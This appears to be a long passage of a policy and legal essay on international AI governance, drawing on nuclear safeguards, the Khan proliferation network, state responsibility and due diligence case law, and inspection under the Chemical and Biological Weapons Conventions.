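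A national security exclusion would also weaken an AI treaty more than it weakens nuclear safeguards. A government can open its power reactors to inspectors and keep its warhead plants closed, but AI's civil and military uses are not separate in that way. If military use were enough for an exclusion, either government could exempt a laboratory by giving it a defense contract.

But the events of 1967 are also encouraging, because private competition got the IAEA into American plants. If an AI treaty sent inspectors to Mistral in France but not to OpenAI, Mistral would have the same complaint Japan's nuclear industry once had, that its American competitors escaped inspection. The French government might well refuse to join until the Americans accepted inspection too.

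### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a bomb program and then an export business out of drawings, machine parts and the names of suppliers. Safeguards did not cover these because they track nuclear material.

In 1972 Khan took a job in Amsterdam at FDO, an engineering subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco was a new venture by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to develop centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium gas. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he translated German documents there about an advanced design. After India tested a nuclear device in May of that year, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. When he left the Netherlands at the end of 1975, he had centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

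Pakistan gave Khan a laboratory and had him build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. His agents bought parts in Europe, often from the same suppliers. Many of the sales were legal, or close to it, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than the tubes, valves and power supplies that went into them. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest him. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

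By then the network had moved from buying to selling. Iran had bought centrifuge drawings and parts through middlemen in Dubai in 1987. North Korea also received centrifuges. Libya, the most ambitious customer, began buying in 1997 and eventually ordered enough parts for thousands of centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb.

The network spread Libya's order across several countries. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, machined centrifuge components. It said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the piping to feed gas through the plant. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman with a computer company in Dubai, coordinated much of the work.

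In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy while it was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its program. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistan never let the IAEA question him directly.

All four gaps appear in this story. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, which left a legal gap at the center of the network. Malaysia had joined and accepted safeguards, but the factory there held no uranium, so inspectors had nothing to count. Malaysia also had no general law for licensing exports of such parts. The knowledge gap was large because each workshop handled only part of the job. Splitting the work among countries also exploited the territorial gap, since if one government tightened its rules,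 the next order might just go to another country. The political gap existed in Washington as well as Islamabad, because during the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and was reluctant to punish it.

The network was only partly private. Khan ran a state laboratory, his customers were states, and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew. The private companies mattered because they could make what the states wanted without officials asking enough questions.

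The IAEA's board had already approved one remedy, the model Additional Protocol, in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) explains that the protocol extends reporting to fuel-cycle research, to manufacturing and to trade in certain equipment, and lets inspectors take environmental samples in more places. American companies that make centrifuge components now have to report the work even if they never handle uranium. Malaysia signed a protocol only in 2005, a year after Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to outlaw this kind of trade. Reporting under a protocol still depends on the government knowing which workshops to ask.

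The other remedy is export control, which the IAEA does not run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states apply these controls and coordinate them through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Controls on AI chips would likewise depend on governments acting together, whatever powers an AI agency had.

Khan's theft is also the closest nuclear parallel to the theft of model weights, since he took mostly information. But he needed years, a large plant and thousands of precise parts to turn that information into enriched uranium, and each purchase was a chance to catch him. Someone who steals a finished model's weights needs only suitable computers, which may be available to rent, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have less time to detect the theft.

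### Which IAEA tools would carry over to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed the agency's tools one by one, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a single thing to copy or reject. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear program and looked for a counterpart to each in AI, both for model development and for compute. She then rated how technically difficult each would be, whether it needed several governments, who would be willing to do it and how long it would take. She discusses three of them in detail, and her assessments of the three differ widely.

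She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible. The IAEA has an internal database that gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. Private ownership may help, because companies advertise their products and talk to investors. The database would miss whatever a company keeps secret, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found with unreleased models in 2026.

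Voluntary reporting gets a middling score. Some governments give the IAEA more information than it requires, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. In Krawec's AI version, companies would publish extra information about misuse, outside audits and the results of attempts to break their models' protections. Ownership matters here because the reports would come from companies with products to sell rather than from governments. Krawec accepts that the scheme needs the companies' consent and suggests that governments could threaten legislation, since companies might prefer disclosure to a new law.

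The third tool is the physical inventory, an itemized list of the nuclear material at a plant. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec gives it a low score because it would need a central body with the power to make AI developers hand over the list.

That explanation overstates the obstacle that private ownership poses. The IAEA cannot compel a private utility to produce an inventory either, although Euratom, the European nuclear authority, has direct powers over companies. In the United States, the NRC requires companies to report their inventories, and the government passes the figures to the IAEA. A data center inventory could work the same way, with a national regulator collecting the lists and an international agency checking them. The low score is still fair for the next year or so, one of the periods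 Krawec considers, because no such treaty or agency exists.

The bigger difficulty is that inspectors cannot tell from a list of chips what the chips are doing. An inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector needs to be about as capable as the developer to judge what an advanced model can do. The same would be true if a government laboratory had built the model. Private ownership adds a staffing problem, because most new AI PhDs go into industry and an inspectorate would have to recruit from the companies it was inspecting or compete with them for staff.

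Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what the agency learns elsewhere. In 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua. Krawec suggests studying whether satellite and thermal images could reveal how data centers operate. If they could, a company that left half its chips off an inventory would also have to explain its heat and electricity use. Such checks are much better at finding a hidden data center than a forbidden experiment inside a declared one.

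### What is left of the ownership premise

The governments of the five recognized nuclear powers own their countries' warheads, and when private contractors build missiles or run weapons laboratories, they do so on government orders. Nobody has tested whether a treaty could control privately owned warheads, because no government has allowed a company to own a warhead.

Safeguards on civil nuclear material do not depend on state ownership. The United States gave up its ownership of nuclear fuel before the NPT existed, and in some of the countries under the strictest safeguards, the nuclear plants are private. Licensing gives a government enough power over the operator, and outsiders can check compliance by measuring the material. This works best, however, in countries whose governments want to comply.

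Frontier AI companies resemble a civil nuclear industry, but some of what they own may be closer to a weapon than to a power station. The nearest nuclear equivalent is probably an enrichment plant, and governments have been more cautious with those than with reactors. Three states set up the enrichment company Urenco under their own treaty, and two of them still hold shares. They needed to know where the centrifuges were, control who could buy them and admit inspectors, but they did not need to own the whole company. The American and Chinese governments could in principle impose the same requirements on their AI companies' data centers, but the NPT has never required either country to accept full inspection of its own civil nuclear industry.

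## When a state is responsible for what a company does

International law already has rules on when a country is responsible for harm that began with a private company. These rules apply even where no treaty mentions AI, so they might close some of the legal gap before anyone drafts a new agreement.

A state can be responsible in two ways. Under attribution, the law treats a company's conduct as the state's own act. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others under its authority. If a state fails in that duty, it is responsible only for that failure, and the harmful act is still the company's.

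In 2007, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, applied both ideas in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys there in 1995. The court held that the killings were not Serbia's act, because the killers were not part of the Serbian state and Serbia had not directed or controlled the operation. But it held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and did not use it.

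### The tests for attribution

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments, but judges rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints the articles with the commission's commentary, records 154 references to them by courts and other bodies by January 2010.

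Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct is normally not attributable to the state. The commission noted that a state could in theory be responsible for everything its nationals and companies do, but international law avoids this, partly out of respect for people who act independently of the state. OpenAI's acts are therefore not attributable to the United States just because the company is American. Four exceptions matter for AI.

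A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and city governments. If soldiers use a company's model to choose a target, the strike is their state's act, whoever built the model. A defense contract does not make an independent company a state organ.

Another exception covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests are acts of the state although its ticket sales are not. An AI company would meet this test if a law let its system decide visa applications, but only for those decisions. Permission to do business is not enough, so licensing a training run would not make it an act of the state.

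A state is also responsible for conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. The leading case is Nicaragua v. United States, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control," but the ICJ kept its stricter test in the Srebrenica case.

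Whether a state is responsible for what a company with defense contracts does depends on the particular job. If an intelligence agency hires the company to break into a foreign network, the break-in is the state's act. Selling a chatbot to the public is not, no matter how much of the company's revenue comes from the military. Defense contracts also don't prove that the government controls the company in general. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, an opinion piece, recounts that the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. The cryptography pause of 2026 suggests a closer relationship, but asking companies to stop is different from directing an attack. If the National Security Agency told them which foreign codes to break, their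 work would probably count as an act of the United States.

International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when a government is one of them, so part ownership by a state does not by itself make the company's conduct attributable to that state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by a state-owned oil company, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to order the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to a state in other cases, where the state had used its control of the company to get a particular result. Funds backed by Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, but those shares alone would not make Zhipu's conduct attributable to China. If a government nationalized an AI laboratory but kept it as a separate company, much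 of the laboratory's commercial conduct might still not be attributable to the state.

Finally, a state can adopt private conduct as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and at first the seizure was not attributable to Iran. The ICJ held that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue and other Iranian authorities went along. Praise alone does not count as adoption. But if an AI company's agents broke into a foreign network on their own initiative, and the company's home government then took over the access and kept using it, the continuing intrusion would be attributable to that government.

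Most of what AI companies do meets none of these tests. According to an opinion piece in UN Today, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions, with no government mandate. If one of those firms had used it to attack a foreign bank, the attack would not have been an act of the United States under any of the four tests.

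### The duty to take reasonable care

Due diligence is the more promising route, and one of its oldest cases concerns a private arms maker. In 1862 a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, a warship for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government, which failed to act before the ship sailed. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had not used due diligence and ordered it to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. They rejected the excuse that British law gave the government too little power to intervene.

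The *Trail Smelter* case also involved a private company, whose smelter in British Columbia emitted fumes that damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal also set limits on the smelter's emissions. It did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless, because Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage.

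Knowledge was the main issue in the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States." Control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew, but the court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania knew about the mines and held it responsible for not warning the ships.

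The *Pulp Mills* case shows that a state can win on this point even when it has broken other duties. Uruguay authorized two mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and a Finnish company, Botnia, built one of them. According to the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a press release on the judgment, the judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay should have informed the two countries' joint river commission before it issued the permits. But they found by eleven to three that Uruguay had not broken its duty to prevent pollution, because there was "no conclusive evidence" that it had lacked diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. The court declared that Argentina was right about the procedure but refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation.

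The judgment also said that care requires a state to have suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement," for private operators as well as public ones. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, quotes this passage. The state must also assess the risk before approving a project that might do serious harm across a border.

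The ICJ explained what the standard requires in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The more likely and more serious the harm, the more a state must do. It must seek the scientific information it needs, and a rich country with capable institutions must do more than a poor one. A government that never tested its companies' most dangerous models could not safely plead ignorance, especially if it was the American or Chinese government. A state may also have to notify and consult the countries at risk. *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), a note by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that a state may be in breach if it regulates private actors inadequately.

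The court added that nonbinding standards can help show what counts as reasonable care. For AI, one such standard could be the guidance that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, released in 2026. The AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, an Australian government summary, describes it as a framework for companies to manage risks when they develop or use AI. "Due diligence" there means a company's own checks, not the state's duty. But a government that let its companies ignore widely accepted checks would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

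The duty concerns effort, so harm alone does not prove a breach. Harm can occur even in a state with good laws and competent inspectors. Under the commission's Article 14, however, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government that ignores a dangerous laboratory has not yet broken that duty if nothing has gone wrong, but it may have broken a separate duty to assess the risk or warn its neighbors. Uruguay broke such a duty before the mill had discharged anything.

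### A general duty or a set of specific ones?

It is uncertain how far a state's duty of due diligence extends beyond pollution, mines and the other subjects that courts have considered. On the conventional view, due diligence is a standard of care within particular rules, such as those on preventing genocide or protecting embassies, so a state has no such duty where no rule exists.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, argues that due diligence could become one of the general rules of state responsibility, which would help determine when states answer for private conduct in any field. He acknowledges that the International Law Commission considered due diligence while preparing its articles and left it out. His paper therefore proposes a change in the law, and State C could not safely rely on it today.

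The *Corfu Channel* judgment gives more support to a general duty, since it refers to acts contrary to other states' rights and is not confined to mines. Courts have also been willing to extend the environmental version. In the climate proceedings, some states argued that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage across a border, like the fumes from Trail, but the climate opinion rejected that argument. However, this extension, from local to global pollution, still concerned harm to the environment, which does not include a hospital's computers.

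Governments disagree about whether states have a binding duty to prevent computer attacks from their territory. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts involving information technology, but it called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since said that the duty is binding. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a duty. An AI treaty could settle the question for its parties by writing the duty down, as Britain and the United States did for the *Alabama* arbitration.

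### What State C could claim

If the attacker in the A-B-C case worked for a government, State C should first consider that government's responsibility. Suppose instead that he was an ordinary criminal who used the company's model, running on servers in State A, to attack the hospital.

Attribution fails against both A and B, because neither government ordered, controlled or adopted what happened. To succeed on due diligence against A, State C would have to prove that:

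- A owed it a duty, under a treaty or under the *Corfu Channel* rule;
- A knew, or should have known, that people could use the model this way;
- A could reasonably have done something about it, such as requiring tests before release, and did not.

If C wants compensation, it must also show that A's failure caused the deaths. The ICJ's climate opinion required a causal link between the wrongful act and the injury, as China Daily reported. This requirement can defeat a strong claim. In the Srebrenica case, the court refused compensation because it could not be sure enough that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had tried. A would argue that the criminal could have used another company's model, or one whose weights anyone can download.

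The claim against B, where the company trained the model, is weaker. The training hurt nobody, and B may have known only that a large data center was using a great deal of electricity. The claim would be much stronger if C had warned B during the attack and the attack had been running on servers in B, because B would then have known about it and been able to stop it. If both states were at fault, C could claim from each, though it could not recover the same loss twice.

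If C's claim succeeded, A would have to end any continuing breach and make reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the breach, for example with an apology. The harm to the patients can't be undone, so C would mostly want money and an assurance that A would supervise its companies better. If the company had published the weights, it would also be too late to stop their spread. The commentary says of a similar duty, to keep certain information from being published, that publication may defeat its entire purpose.

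State C also needs a court that can hear its claim. The ICJ can do so only if both states have consented in some form. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during the dispute with Nicaragua, and China has none in force. To sue either of them, C would probably need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. Otherwise C could take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations toward A in proportion to the injury, but a small country has little to withhold from a large one. Even if C wins in court, it may not be paid promptly. The ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain for the Corfu mines in 1949, but Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

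Getting evidence may be the hardest part for C, which would want the company's safety tests, internal warnings and records of who used the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risks in frontier AI, argues that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for policymakers and researchers to assess companies' safety claims. A foreign government would find it harder still. C also could not lawfully break into the company's servers. After the Corfu explosions, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect proof, and the ICJ held that it had violated Albania's sovereignty. State A might also keep its own tests of the model secret. When the judges in the Corfu case asked Britain for certain naval orders, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

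### Using the cloud companies

Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) suggests that states carry out their due diligence duties by regulating the businesses that supply compute, including cloud companies. This would let states act earlier against influence campaigns, computer attacks and surveillance that put pressure on another country but stay below the level that clearly triggers the rules on force or intervention. Domestic liability usually comes after the damage, and international law is often hard to use until someone can attribute the conduct to a state.

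These businesses know who their customers are and can watch for certain uses. Under Luo's framework, a government could require them to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend service in particular cases. The extent of these duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what the provider knew, how much control and leverage it had, and what means were reasonably available. Providers would owe these duties under national law, and Luo does not claim that international law binds them directly.

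In the A-B-C case, State B could have required the data center's owner to report the training run, so that B would have known about it and C would have had somewhere to look for evidence. The proposal works best when the developer rents its computers from another company. Google owns its data centers, so it would be reporting on itself. Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in companies whose work they would have to monitor. A provider may also see how many chips a customer is using without being able to tell what the model has learned. Luo applies the framework only where states already have a due diligence duty, so the framework does not establish whether they have one for AI.

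### How much of the legal gap remains

Governments have faced claims under international law over what private companies did, in cases involving a smelter, a shipyard and a pulp mill. But such claims mostly come after the harm, their legal basis is uncertain outside a few fields, and the company may hold the evidence. They are a poor substitute for a rule that stops a dangerous training run, particularly if the harm would be too great for any country to pay for.

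A treaty could remove much of the uncertainty. It could make states responsible for private activity outright, as the Outer Space Treaty does, or oblige them to supervise companies they sponsor, as the law of seabed mining does. It could also give a court jurisdiction and give inspectors access to companies' records. The most useful change might be to add duties that a state can break before anyone is hurt, such as duties to pass a law by a certain date, to test models above a certain size, and to notify the other parties of large training runs. If State A missed the deadline for its law, State C could complain the next day, without proving what A knew about any particular model.

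## National implementing laws and the inspection of private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on duties of this kind. A member breaks it by failing to pass the required implementing law or file a yearly declaration, even if nobody has made a weapon. Many of the plants its inspectors visit belong to private companies, so the convention is the best test of whether a treaty between states can regulate an industry through domestic law.

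### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII of the convention requires each member to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its duties, in line with its own constitution. It must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the convention forbids to states, and it must make violations a crime. The criminal law must also cover the member's citizens abroad, but this rule mentions only "natural persons" (human beings), so it does not require a member to prosecute its companies for what they do in other countries. Each member also sets up a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and domestic companies.

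Britain's law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and its national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain chemicals to give the authority information and to admit inspectors. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority deals with about 350 organizations a year.

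A company's reporting duties depend on the chemical. The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a further category for plants that make ordinary organic (carbon-based) chemicals but could switch to making weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is on Schedule 2 because it is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas.

| Category | What it covers | Size at which a site is open to inspection | UK organizations declaring, 2025 | UK inspections, 2025 |
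|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents, with very few peaceful uses | Any declared production site | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 | Past weapons chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes a year | 0 | 0 |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary products of adaptable plants | 200 tonnes a year | 66 | 3 |

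Britain had a fifth inspection in 2025, at a government site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The Schedule 1 site also belongs to the government, so only three of the five inspections were at industrial plants.

Companies report what they did last year and, for scheduled chemicals, what they expect to do next year. The national authority combines these reports and must send the past year's figures to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end. Smaller users of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals also report, and 253 organizations contributed figures to the resulting national total in 2025. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter. Apart from a few exemptions, nobody in Britain may make, hold or use them without a license. Eleven organizations received a license in 2025, and only two of those may produce the chemicals.

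According to the UK National Authority's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW chooses sites with a computer program that weighs the risk each declaration suggests and the date of the last visit. A British Schedule 2 site can expect inspectors every three or four years. The company gets at least 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 site and at least 120 hours at a Schedule 3 or ordinary chemical site. The government cannot refuse the inspection.

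Two to four inspectors usually come, escorted by two British officials and a technical adviser from the government's defense laboratory. The company begins with a briefing, because the inspectors know little about the plant beyond its declaration. They then walk through the production lines, control rooms, warehouses and waste treatment. They may also ask to see the medical room, presumably because its medicines are a clue to what the workers handle.

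The inspectors then check the declaration against the company's purchase, production and sales records. At a site with scheduled chemicals, they work out a balance of what came in, what the plant made or used, and what went out, much as nuclear inspectors do. They occasionally ask for samples, which the company's staff take while the inspectors watch.

Within a day of finishing, the inspectors write a draft report. The company and the national authority can correct mistakes in it and point out sensitive business information. Small errors, such as an incorrect name for the owner, go into the report for the company to fix in its next declaration. An undeclared production line is more serious and calls for a corrected declaration. British officials also check that the inspectors' computers are clean before the inspection team leaves.

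The worst finding is an "uncertainty," which means that inspectors could not rule out a diversion to weapons because the company lacked records or denied access to a building. Other members would take it as a sign that Britain was not complying, and Britain could prosecute the company under the 1996 act. As in the nuclear system, the company answers only to its own government, and its refusal to cooperate becomes a diplomatic problem for that government.

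### How far the system reaches

As of March 2026, 131 of the OPCW's 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures the Chemical Weapons Convention requires (OPCW 2026). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had no law or had not reported one. The Marshall Islands passed its law only in September 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect.

Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plant sites open to inspection. The average site could therefore expect a visit about once every twenty years, although riskier sites were visited much more often. Companies probably tolerate the inspections partly because they are so infrequent. Inspections can deter a company from diverting chemicals at a declared plant, but they are a poor way to find undeclared plants.

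It also depends on the government's good faith, as Syria has shown. The OPCW says Syria's first declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. The new Syrian authorities, who took over in December 2024, have promised to cooperate. But when an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, they were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

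An AI treaty would need implementing laws in the United States, China, and the other countries that host very large data centers, but it could do without one in a country like the Marshall Islands for some time.

### Warrants, trade secrets and the American limits

A government that lets foreign inspectors into a private factory must respect its own constitution and convince the owner that competitors will not get the company's secrets.

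The convention's main answer to the second problem is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. UKNA lists several methods. A company can put away unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also let inspectors pick buildings or filing cabinets at random instead of seeing them all. The company must still show that it is complying, and UKNA warns that covering up too much will arouse suspicion. In Britain, unauthorized disclosure of information that the government obtained under the act is a crime.

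In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections at any time and in any place, and no right to refuse them. By 1997, when the Senate approved the finished convention, many senators wanted protection from the inspectors. The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions. One required the president to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming American chemical, biotechnology and drug companies. Under another, if an OPCW employee disclosed an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the United States would withhold half its annual payment unless the OPCW waived the employee's immunity or the matter was resolved to the company's satisfaction.

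The Senate also insisted on search warrants, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Congress set out the procedure in the implementing act of 1998, now in the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason." If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. For a routine inspection, the government must show, among other things, that the plant is one that must report, that the OPCW selected it properly and that the visit has a permitted purpose, but it does not have to suspect wrongdoing. If it shows all this, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. Anyone who willfully blocks an authorized inspection breaks the law.

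A challenge inspection, which one member requests against another, requires a criminal warrant, so the government would have to show probable cause to believe that someone had violated the act. That could be hard to do in time, because the convention provides for only 12 hours' notice and the evidence might come from a foreign government unwilling to reveal its sources.

Congress also limited what inspectors may do. Some limits match the convention, such as a ceiling of 20 routine inspections a year at Schedule 3 and ordinary chemical sites, but others are tighter. The act allows only one routine inspection of an ordinary site a year under a warrant, while the convention allows two. Inspectors may not look at research, patent, pricing, financial or personnel data unless the convention requires it. Samples from American sites may not leave the country for analysis, so if on-site tests were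 inconclusive, other members would have to rely on a laboratory in the United States.

The most important limit is that the president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Under the convention, however, a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, as Wasil and colleagues note. A president who refused one would be acting lawfully under US law, but the other members could still judge the United States to be in breach of the convention. No one has tested this because, according to UKNA, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

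These limits show that a legislature can weaken a treaty when turning it into domestic law. An AI treaty would be most vulnerable to this if it left access vague. The American ban on looking at research data does not apply where the convention requires access, so the drafters of an AI treaty could preserve access by naming exactly which records inspectors must see.

### *Bond v. United States*

The 1998 act also made it a federal crime for anyone to use or possess a chemical weapon, and its broad wording let prosecutors apply it to a personal dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered her best friend's child. On at least 24 visits to the friend's house, Bond spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox, doorknob and car door. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the act, and she received a six-year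 prison sentence.

The Supreme Court ruled for Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that U.S. states normally prosecute local crimes and that Congress had not clearly said the act should cover them. He also noted that the convention creates obligations only for countries. Without an act of Congress, American courts could not have enforced it against Bond or anyone else.

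Bond had also argued that signing a treaty could not give Congress powers beyond those in the Constitution. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the court had held that if a treaty is valid, the law that carries it out is valid too. Roberts avoided ruling on this larger question by reading the chemical weapons act narrowly, the New York Times reported. The 1920 decision therefore still stands, although Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas wanted to limit it.

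*Bond* is unlikely to stop an American law that carries out an AI treaty. Frontier AI companies sell their products across the country and abroad, and Congress has the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce with or without a treaty. In Bond's case, the appeals court found that the government had given up the commerce argument. The decision matters more for how Congress words the law. If Congress made it a federal crime for anyone to "misuse" an AI model, a court might well read the words narrowly, but a rule for companies that train models above a stated size would be much clearer.

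### Why chemical companies agreed and drug companies did not

The American chemical industry helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would open its plants to inspectors. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators, took part in trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. A 1993 congressional study of the convention, archived on The Black Vault, lists a DuPont lawyer and a Dow Chemical manager among its expert reviewers. Britain also consulted its industry intensively before the convention took effect.

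Companies had a commercial reason to support the convention. From 2000, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The industry was not in the business of making nerve gas, and it also had a reputation to protect.

Britain's three industrial inspections in 2025 suggest that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention exaggerated the burden of inspections, at least for the average company. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* had argued that inspections would impose heavy costs on American chemical companies and might even extend to farm businesses that used certain fertilizers.

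The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program while it was a member. From 1995 to 2001, a group of member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

American drug and biotechnology companies had opposed routine visits, and their objections were reasonable. A company's most valuable possession might be a single strain of microbe, and a visitor could carry away enough on a swab to grow more. The companies also feared that a visit would start rumors that they were making weapons. They would have gained little in return, because staying outside the protocol carried no trade penalty like the one in the chemical convention.

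It is harder to establish how much this opposition mattered. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection to worries about proprietary information, but elsewhere in the paper they stress a different reason, that the protocol would not have caught violators. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador to the talks, said that a country could still hide a weapons program in facilities it did not have to declare.

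Mahley's argument was serious. A chemical weapons program needs tonnes of ingredients, but a few germs can multiply into a large stock within days, so inspectors cannot add up what came in and what went out. Breweries and vaccine plants also use much of the same equipment as a biological weapons program. Negotiators had weakened the visits, partly to reassure companies, which made it easier to argue that the draft would detect too little.

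The US government had other motives too. The press revealed in September 2001 that it had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory for defensive research, projects that declarations and visits might have exposed. The Bush administration was also suspicious of arms control generally, including treaties that had nothing to do with drug companies. That December it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

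Britain and Germany had large drug industries with similar secrets, yet their governments supported the protocol. This is the best evidence that industry alone did not decide the American rejection. The companies' opposition probably made it easier for the American government to reject the protocol, but the government had enough reasons of its own to do so.

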